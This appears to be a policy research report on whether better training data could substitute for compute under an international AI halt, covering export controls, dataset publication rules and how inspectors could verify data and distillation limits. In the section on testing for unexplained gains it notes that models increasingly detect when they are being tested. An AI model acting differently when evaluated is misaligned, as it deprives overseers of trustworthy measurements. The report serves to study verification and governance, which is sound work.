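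The paper attributes DeepSeek's efficiency to architecture and lower-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek's own account, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), emphasises designing software and hardware together. In Barnett's catalogue, two of the five innovations DeepSeek developed itself are architectures, three are training methods, and none concerns data. At least in what it published, DeepSeek responded to scarce chips mainly by getting more out of each chip.

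ModelBest fits the substitution argument better. It used the 110-hour test to choose the training data for *MiniCPM4* (2025), a family of models small enough for personal devices. But laboratories outside China, with easier access to chips, produced FineWeb, DataComp-LM and Olmix, so interest in better data doesn't depend on a chip shortage. Other companies' models have been the clearer substitute for chips in China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reported that the spread of distillation there could undercut the chip controls.

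In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened the controls by restricting Chinese companies' access to chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's rate of progress would fall by half or more. The gap would not change if better data could fully replace chips, so better data seems to be a partial substitute at best.

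This is a forecast from unnamed sources. The effect of chip restrictions is also hard to isolate, because OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation, Chinese developers' best substitute for chips, at about the same time. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames both measures for delays to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes the two happening together.

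The Chinese experience under export controls could understate or overstate how much a worldwide cap would push researchers toward data. Export controls leave developers with fewer chips, so they can run fewer experiments, whereas a cap on run size would let them keep their chips. For that reason, the Chinese experience probably understates how much effort would move into data. But Chinese developers can also learn from American companies that still train larger models, publish their methods and sell access to new models that can be used as teachers for distillation. Under a worldwide cap, nobody would be training those larger models. Chinese developers' research is also legal, and competing with uncapped developers gives them an unusually strong reason to look for savings.

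### AI agents as data researchers

This section has so far assumed that people design the experiments, but AI systems could take over much of the trial and error, as Ryan Greenblatt suggested. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) count improvements in data as a kind of software progress that could continue without more chips. They regard limited compute for experiments as a major obstacle, but expect more efficient algorithms to reduce the compute each experiment needs.

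*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments on eight research tasks, including curating pre-training data. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt on each task served as the baseline. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

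Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, and an expert's attempt cost $9,123. The models' final scores, ignoring how quickly they reached them, doubled only about every 14.6 months.

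The tasks were small and had fast, reliable scoring, which most frontier research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no genuinely new components. The best submissions mostly combined or adapted published methods.

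These limits matter less for data work than for inventing a new architecture. A better filter or mixture often combines known methods, and benchmarks measure success quickly, if imperfectly. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance, which matters more for data work because differences between good datasets are often small. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn did not publish results for individual tasks, so the agents' performance on data curation is unknown.

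### If the research became a crime

All of this assumes that data research stays legal. Scher guesses that if an agreement made frontier AI research a crime, research effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its former level, because companies would withdraw money and most people would obey the law. Scher calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments would enforce the ban.

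If research effort fell, progress would probably fall by a smaller proportion, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. At Patel and Han's rate for data, the compute needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in about 11 years. If, for illustration, progress varied with the square root of effort, this would take about 35 years with a tenth of the effort and about 112 years with a hundredth.

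The result depends heavily on whether the ban covers data. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, 2,000 of whom work on data and 8,000 on architectures and training methods. If the ban covers only methods and leaves 10 per cent of the 8,000 in place, the other 7,200 need other work. If half of them move into data, the number of data researchers nearly triples. If the ban covers data as well, between 20 and 200 data researchers remain. A ban on methods alone could therefore cause more substitution than the compute cap, because it would push skilled people into the closest legal work.

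However, counting people may soon be the wrong way to measure effort, because someone willing to break the law could use AI agents. A 16-chip cluster could run sixteen projects the size of a TasteVal task at once and finish them within five days. Scher expects that once AI systems can do the research themselves, compute will be the only input a secret project needs.

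## Whether publishing a curated training dataset spreads capability

A group that can't run many data experiments can still use the results of experiments run by others. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gives away the FineWeb datasets described earlier. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) give away training text on a similar scale. Under the diffusion rule, publishing a dataset spreads capability if it lets more people train models as good as existing ones.

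### What a release contains

Publishing a curated dataset shares the results of the testing behind it as well as the text. Penedo and colleagues used about 80,000 H100-hours to train the small models with which they chose their filters, and another 6,000 to score pages for FineWeb-Edu. The 16-chip cluster that the November 2025 draft leaves unmonitored would need more than seven months to repeat both. Someone who downloads the finished dataset avoids all of this work, including the failed attempts, such as removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots.

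Hugging Face also published its processing code, test models and their scores. On the *FineWeb* page, it recommends which web snapshots to use for training runs below 550 billion tokens. Some of what it published had been private knowledge. Penedo and colleagues note that Meta and Microsoft had already used model-written ratings to filter the unpublished training data for Llama 3 and Phi-3.

### The main releases in 2026

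FineWeb has grown from 15 trillion tokens to 18.5 trillion and includes web pages up to June 2025. Its licence, ODC-By, allows any use that credits the source. A related dataset, FineWeb-2, covers more than 1,000 languages and is based on hundreds of further experiments. The Danish government lists FineWeb-2 in a public catalogue of language resources.

Ai2 released Dolma 3 in November 2025 with its Olmo 3 models. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* holds over 9 trillion tokens under the same licence, and the code is on GitHub. Ai2 also published the mix it trained on, which Ai2 (2025) puts at 5.9 trillion tokens. About three quarters of the mix is web text, and most of the rest is scientific papers and code, according to a summary, *Dolma 3*.

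NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC tries to fix a weakness of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Su, Kong and colleagues, in *Nemotron-CC*, point out that strict filters throw away 90 per cent of the text, which leaves too little for a run of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several quality classifiers and had language models rephrase pages. The larger collection in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, from August 2025, has 6.6 trillion tokens. Two fairly small open models, with 12 billion and about 3 billion active parameters, wrote 2.5 trillion of them. At two operations per parameter for each token, the writing alone took roughly

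2 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (1.63 × 10^12) + 2 × (3 × 10^9) × (8.8 × 10^11) ≈ 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP

That is more than four times the Monitored Threshold, and everyone who downloads the text benefits from it without adding to their own training compute.

The research group EleutherAI and its partners took more care over copyright when they built the Common Pile, a smaller dataset. It contains eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed.

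### Who trains on open data

The best evidence comes from a state-funded German project. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe training the model Soofi S on 26.7 trillion tokens between March and May 2026. The three versions of Nemotron-CC made up half the text in the first and longest phase of training. The team had to buy only one source, an archive of German newspapers, and anyone can obtain the rest, about 99 per cent of the data.

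Soofi S uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb its training took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the proposed Strict Threshold. It outscored Ai2's Olmo 3 32B on average in both English and German, and matched conventional models with 14 to 27 billion parameters. The team also copied NVIDIA's published architecture, so the data doesn't fully explain these results. Still, a team new to this kind of model trained a good one under that cap, almost entirely on downloaded text.

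Smaller projects need even less. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a model trained on 400 billion tokens from four public sources, including DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. Its developers applied just three simple filters of their own. The model has about a billion parameters, and training it took around 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, a quarter of the Monitored Threshold. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes a Turkish model with 151 million parameters, whose training sources include web text derived from FineWeb-2.

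Large companies benefit from published datasets too. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model trained with about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA used Hugging Face's collection of PDF documents in the training mix and turned court decisions from the Common Pile into 5.4 million summaries. Most leading developers don't reveal which datasets they use, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't tell how much they rely on public ones.

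### The case for restricting release

Hugging Face says it aims to lower "the barriers to entry" for anyone who wants to train high-performance language models. A regulator who wants to keep those barriers high could conclude from this that publishing the company's datasets lowers them. The 12-fold saving in compute from newer text, described earlier, came entirely from public datasets, so anyone with a copy could have achieved it.

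Publication also speeds up later work. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* page describes a cycle in which better data produces better models, which then write and grade better data. Outsiders can join this cycle once the data is public. *MixtureVitae* (2025) introduces a dataset that includes rephrased text from Nemotron-CC, and *UltraX* (2026) uses samples of FineWeb and four other open datasets to test a new way of editing training text.

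The draft agreement could cover such releases because it forbids states from publishing banned research. If the Research Controls division banned work on new quality filters, releasing a dataset made with one would arguably count as publishing the result of that work, even without the code. If the division instead classed the work as controlled, Scher's proposed pre-publication review could apply. Scher cites as precedents the US Atomic Energy Act, which makes information on nuclear weapons design secret by default, and the US Invention Secrecy Act, which lets the government block publication of some patent applications. Scher accepts that computer scientists, who often work in public code repositories, would have to change their habits.

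### The case for leaving it alone

The usual reply is that curated text matters most for small models and that leading developers have something better. The claim about leading developers is probably right. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a private mix for which the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about three times as many as the two small models generated for NVIDIA. The leading laboratories also buy expert-written data that no public dataset includes. Publishing web text therefore mostly helps others catch up, so a regulator concerned only with the frontier has little reason to object.

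The point about small models is weaker in a halt, because a cap would stop people from training very large ones. NVIDIA's experiments also suggest that newer releases help models that have already trained on a great deal of text. NVIDIA took a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, that had already trained on 14.9 trillion tokens, and trained it on 100 billion more, including the new legal datasets. Its average score on LegalBench, a set of legal tests, rose from 64.6 to 74.7, but some of those datasets imitate the kinds of questions in the tests, so the gain in general legal ability is probably smaller.

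A better argument for release is that secrecy also does harm, because it blocks research that depends on the training data. OPEN-1B's random seed fixes the order of its training text, so an outsider can reconstruct which text the model was trained on and when. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) lists studies that need this kind of access, such as tracing a model's behaviour to its training data and studying how models acquire and forget knowledge. Safety researchers need it too. O'Brien and colleagues needed searchable training text to test the removal of dangerous biology.

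Publishing a dataset also helps copyright owners. FineWeb records the address of every page, so website owners can check whether their text is there. In January 2025 Hugging Face removed certain websites from the dataset after a legal demand. A company that keeps its dataset secret is much less likely to receive such a demand. Some dataset publishers avoid the problem by using permissively licensed text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) offers about 520 billion tokens of it, including 36 billion in Dutch that no other training corpus contains.

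These benefits require the text to be open, but it need not be the best available. A public dataset filtered with an older method would support most audits and much of the science. This suggests restricting new filtering methods but not ordinary corpora, though the line between the two would be hard to draw.

### Five possible rules

The table applies five rules to the three largest releases, as if each rule had been in force from the start. The delay of one year and the limits of 1 trillion tokens and 10^24 FLOP are only examples.

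| Rule | FineWeb | NVIDIA's August 2025 dataset | Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| One-year delay | Public in April 2025 | Public in August 2026 | Public in November 2026 |
| Text without the recipe | No code, test models or results | No account of methods | No code or published proportions |
| Licence above 1 trillion tokens | Required | Required | Required |
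| Controls on text written by models above 10^24 FLOP | Web text unaffected | Some question-and-answer text stopped | Main mix largely unaffected |

Without a restriction on publishing curated datasets, the compute cap alone would have to limit capability. Soofi S shows how much a developer can do below that cap with public data.

A one-year delay would have kept the second version of Nemotron-CC from the German team until three months after they finished training. That version supplied about a quarter of the text in their first phase. They could have used more of the older datasets, presumably with somewhat worse results. If better data cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.51 a year, people who rely on public text would always need about 50% more compute than they would without the delay. But the compute they needed would keep falling at the same rate, so the delay would give a government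 only one extra year.

Releasing the text without the curation recipe would do the least to limit the spread of capability. A developer who only wants to train a model needs only the text, and can partly recover the recipe from it. For example, FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, so anyone with both can train a classifier to tell the pages that Hugging Face kept from those it dropped. Withholding the recipe would mainly hurt researchers who want to check the work.

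Publishing the recipe but not the text would at least make users do the processing themselves. NVIDIA does something like this with 747 billion tokens of code, releasing only the information needed to rebuild the dataset. But the processing isn't much of an obstacle, since rescoring all of FineWeb would take about 16 days on 16 chips.

A licence requirement based on size would target the wrong datasets. RedPajama-v2, an older dataset of about 30 trillion tokens, would need a licence despite doing worse than FineWeb-Edu in Penedo and colleagues' tests. Publishers could also split their data to stay under the limit, so it would have to apply to everything a publisher releases. FineWeb already comes in separate snapshots, the largest of which has 252 billion tokens. NVIDIA already uses a form of licensing, but for a different purpose. Users must share their contact details and promise to use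 the data only for training models, which is the use a halt would need to control.

The narrowest rule would restrict the publication of text written by the strongest models. It would have stopped NVIDIA from releasing the reasoning questions and answers it generated with DeepSeek-V3, which is above the limit. It would have allowed the 2.5 trillion tokens of web text that the two smaller models wrote, if both were below the limit. FineWeb-Edu is a borderline case because Llama 3 70B graded the sample pages but wrote none of the text. The rule fits concerns about distillation, since a public set of a strong model's answers lets anyone train a student without access to the teacher. It would do almost nothing about better web filters. A government worried about those would need to review work before publication and accept the loss to science.

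### Datasets that people have already copied

None of these rules could withdraw data that is already public. HelioV's Hugging Face collection *FineWeb* shows 442,000 downloads of the main dataset, though many are presumably repeats or automated. All of FineWeb takes up about 50 terabytes, while FineWeb-Edu would need roughly 3.5 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Copies also appear on sites the publisher doesn't control. *FineWiki*, a Hugging Face version of Wikipedia in 325 languages, is available from a Chinese hosting site. Other datasets include altered versions of the text, such as OpenCSG's *Finweb-Edu-Chinese-v2.2* (2026), a Chinese educational dataset derived from FineWeb. A court order against Hugging Face would not remove OpenCSG's dataset.

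Past removals of published data have had limited effect. Hugging Face deleted the disputed websites from FineWeb but continued to offer earlier versions of the dataset. It also took down MATH, the set of competition problems, after a copyright complaint, but *The Distillation Game* still reported results on it in 2026.

A publication rule would therefore affect only improvements on today's datasets. The draft's whitelist could list the datasets a developer may use in approved runs above the Monitored Threshold, regardless of what copies exist elsewhere. Below that threshold, anyone with a copy of FineWeb could keep filtering it in new ways, and would break a publication rule only by sharing the result.

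## Whether inspectors could check rules on data and distillation

A whitelist of datasets, like any other rule on data, works only if inspectors can tell whether a developer followed it. Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 verification mechanisms, four of which directly concern data. Inspectors could review training data for prohibited improvements, limit the share of code in it, test finished models for unexplained gains, or help companies keep valuable datasets from spreading. Scher acknowledges gaps in all four.

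### What inspectors would look at

In a data review, the developer logs its training data and gives inspectors access. The inspectors have to establish that the model trained on this data and nothing else, and then that the data complies with the rules. Scher writes that methods for establishing what a model trained on need more research, and that it may be hard for an agreement to define what counts as a data improvement.

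Scher gives the example of a rule that limits code to 5 per cent of training tokens and caps the model's score on tests of AI research ability. The aim is to prevent models that could automate forbidden research. To check the code limit, inspectors would need the training data and a program that separates code from other text. The cap on scores is the weaker half, because nobody can yet put a reliable upper bound on what a model can do.

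Testing for unexplained gains requires access to the model but not to its data. If an agreement restricts both compute and research, a model that performs much better than its training compute would predict is a sign that somebody improved the data or training methods. But researchers are poor at predicting capability from inputs, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. On Amodei's invented scale, where ten times the compute adds 20 percentage points, a compute multiplier of 1.2 adds only 1.6 points. A 500-question test has a standard error of about 2.2 points for a model that gets half the questions right. Such tests could therefore reveal a large improvement but would usually miss a small one. They also couldn't show whether a gain came from data, a better algorithm or distillation.

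Developers could at least prove their models' test scores without handing over the models. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the inspector chooses the test questions. The developer then produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 512-token text, so 500 such texts would take about 18 hours.

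To secure datasets, inspectors would check how companies store and share expert-written problems and training environments. They could confirm that the security measures work, but could hardly confirm that no copy had ever leaked. Scher expects securing datasets to delay forbidden projects at first without giving lasting assurance, and doesn't count it as verification in the usual sense.

### Proving which data trained a model

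Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named the underlying problem "proof of training data". A developer must convince an inspector that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. In their method, the developer hands over the data in training order, the code, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. Repeating the whole run would cost too much, so the inspector uses the fact that a model predicts text it has just seen unusually well. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the measure is

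M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

If the developer's account is true, M should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 and in open models with up to a billion parameters. Testing 1 per cent of the data used about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the training.

The measure works only for text the developer has declared. To find undeclared text, inspectors have to repeat parts of the training run, and Choi and colleagues warn that small additions can go unnoticed. Their method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model generates the data during training, and this is a serious gap for rules on verified synthetic data.

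Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, have gone furthest in closing the gap on undeclared text. Their software records every update to the weights in a signed chain, with fingerprints of the weights and the data, and recomputes a random sample of updates. On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it lengthened training by at most 19 per cent and caught added data far more reliably than Choi's method. If the software checks 1 per cent of updates and undeclared text affects m of them, the chance of checking at least one affected update is

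1 − 0.99^m

The chance of detection is 63 per cent if 100 updates are affected and 99.3 per cent if 500 are. Most data improvements would affect many more than that. Suppose a developer added 32 billion tokens of a teacher's answers to a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, with 4 million tokens per update. The answers would fill about 8,000 updates, so detection would be practically certain if the method worked at that scale.

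Nobody has shown that it does. The 30-billion-parameter model in such a run is 15 times the size of the largest model Liu and Sharma tested. They also assume that a developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records. That assumption is safer for academics on a public leaderboard than for a government.

Proving every training step cryptographically would remove that assumption, but it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At three minutes each, proving 10,000 steps would take about three weeks.

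*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes proving only a random sample of the computation, with devices on the data centre's network recording what the chips send one another. It estimates that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a very large run and that a working prototype is about three years away. The design has 13 open problems and doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

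### Recognising AI-written text

Even a perfect proof of training data shows only which files a developer used. To check compliance with a cap on synthetic data, inspectors also need to know whether people or AI models wrote those files.

Detectors now do very well in the simplest case, telling text written entirely by AI from text written by people. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested them on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of the AI texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. Pangram 4.1, a specialised detector, also caught 97 per cent and flagged none of the human texts. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or its competitor GPTZero on 200 human texts.

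Text that combines a person's ideas with a model's wording is harder to detect. This includes rewritten web pages, a common kind of synthetic training data. In a smaller sample, the best closed models recognised 77 to 81 per cent of such text. Looking for mixed text also causes more false alarms. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positives on essays from before ChatGPT rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence.

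An inspector who needs only the overall share can correct for known error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

But the detection rate depends on the kind of text. If a detector flags 16 per cent of a dataset and false positives are negligible, the true synthetic share is about 16.5 per cent if models wrote the flagged text outright, and 20 per cent if they rewrote human pages and the detector catches 80 per cent of those. Under a cap of 18 per cent, the developer would be within the limit in the first case and over it in the second. Desai and colleagues also tested only prose, such as news, essays and fiction, so their results provide little evidence about synthetic code or worked mathematics, which probably matter more for capability.

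Ordinary web text is already partly synthetic. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in August 2026, 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained text that AI had written or edited, and that the share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. A developer could therefore exceed a 20 per cent cap on synthetic text without generating any itself. A rule could count only text that the developer had generated or bought, but inspectors would then need to know where the text came from, which they can't learn from a detector.

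Inspectors would need to examine more than the finished model. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a new method found about 15 per cent of the synthetic documents in a model's fine-tuning data, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The best older method found 11 per cent.

### Five rules, from easiest to hardest to check

The table ranks five possible rules. All of them depend on some proof that the developer used no other data.

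| Rule | What inspectors would check | Main further obstacle | How crude the rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitelist of datasets | Whether files match approved ones | Keeping the list current | Bars all new data, however harmless |
| Domain limit | Share of code, or of another subject | Borderline documents | Treats good and bad code alike |
| Cap on synthetic share | Share that models wrote | Rewritten text and AI text on the web | Treats spam and verified proofs alike |
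| Permitted teacher models | Which model wrote each text | Many models are hard to tell apart | Ignores how developers select the answers |
| Ban on "data improvements" | Whether the data makes models better | No agreed baseline or tests | Targets the effect that matters |

A whitelist is easy to check because a computer can reduce each file to a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposed security processor, attached to each AI chip, that could verify training data this way. But a file with a corrected typo would fail the check. So would a new medical archive, or a dataset from which O'Brien and colleagues had removed dangerous biology. FineWeb-Edu would pass if it was on the list, however much it helped a developer. If developers could apply to add datasets, the rule would be less crude, but officials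 would then have to decide whether each new dataset was an improvement.

Inspectors can check a limit on a domain's share of a dataset by sampling. If they sample about 70,000 random documents, a standard statistical bound puts the chance of understating the share by more than one percentage point at less than one in a million, however large the dataset. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) found that a small classifier could sort text from GitHub, Wikipedia, scientific papers and three other sources with 98 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy was only 75 per cent on three similarly filtered web datasets, so inspectors could use it to enforce a limit on code much better than a ban on a particular web filter.

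Inspectors could cross-check a developer's figures against the model itself. *LLMSurgeon* (2026) uses text a model generates to estimate the share of each subject in its training data. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) examined tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, and inferred that code made up 30 per cent of the data used to train Llama 3's tokenizer. That is six times Scher's example limit of 5 per cent, although a tokenizer's training data may differ from the model's. The limit would still allow 275 billion tokens of code in a run of 5.5 trillion, and developers could keep improving that code. It would also hold back programming assistants that have nothing to do with AI research.

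A list of permitted teachers addresses the concern about distillation more directly, but inspectors often can't identify the teacher from text alone. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98 per cent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but no detector was right more than 35 per cent of the time for eight other developers. The detectors usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude. Identifying the company also isn't enough if the list permits only some of its models.

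Records of how developers generated the text would be better evidence. Inspectors could have a model named in the records regenerate a sample of its answers, or require proof that it produced them. Xia and colleagues list one system that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100. Proving all 4 billion tokens in the fine-tuning example from the distillation section would take that chip well over two years, but a 1 per cent sample would take about nine days. Neither check would show who or what wrote text that a developer had bought or collected from the web.

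To enforce a ban on data improvements themselves, inspectors would have to train models on the old and new data and compare them. The result could depend on the tests and the size of the training run. They would also be running the experiments that the ban forbids. Scher suggests limiting the amount of synthetic data, the models that generate it or the subjects it covers instead. These limits are easier to check but less closely tied to capability.

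### Trade secrets and private records

Developers usually keep training data secret, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) assumed that they would refuse to show it to inspectors. Choi's method requires developers to disclose the data, the weights and the code. Under the November draft, American and Chinese inspectors would examine training runs, so each country could learn from the other's developers. An inspector could remember the proportions of a data mixture or the prompt used in a filter. Inspections could therefore spread the techniques that a research ban is meant to contain.

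Some data, such as hospital records or customers' messages, is also private for other reasons. It isn't fully protected even if inspectors never look at it directly. *idSCD* (2026), which introduces a way to identify training datasets from a model's weights, warns that the same technique could reveal confidential information.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taking random samples from records that developers can't change afterwards and examining them on computers with no outside connection. An automated reviewer could report violations and nothing else, which would keep most of the data from human inspectors, but both governments would have to trust the reviewer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a method that would let a developer prove, without showing the data, that a public classifier flags less than a set share of it. This would suit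 a limit on data from a particular domain or a cap on synthetic data, but not a limit on improvements in data quality, because there is no public classifier for whether data is better than before.

Governments could also avoid inspecting data altogether. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* describes a way to verify that a data centre running existing models is not also training a frontier model. This would protect more secrets than any data review, but it would enforce a limit on training, not on what developers do with text.

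### Data work on ordinary computers

Monitoring AI chips would miss much of the research. People can write expert problems on laptops, simple filters run on ordinary processors, and experiments with the data often need only a few AI chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster less powerful than eight H100s.

Inspectors would therefore do best to check data when a developer submits it for a large, monitored run. Scher makes this argument about new training methods, which a secret project would want to use on big clusters, and it applies equally to datasets. These checks would miss runs too small to need approval, such as fine-tuning a small model on a teacher model's answers, because the developer would never have to submit the data.

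Governments would have to rely on people to detect work that never reaches a monitored cluster. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering the most effective ways to find covert projects. These methods seem best suited to detecting large purchases of expert data, which involve contracts, payments and hundreds of contributors. They seem least suited to detecting a new data filter, which one researcher or an AI agent can write in an afternoon.
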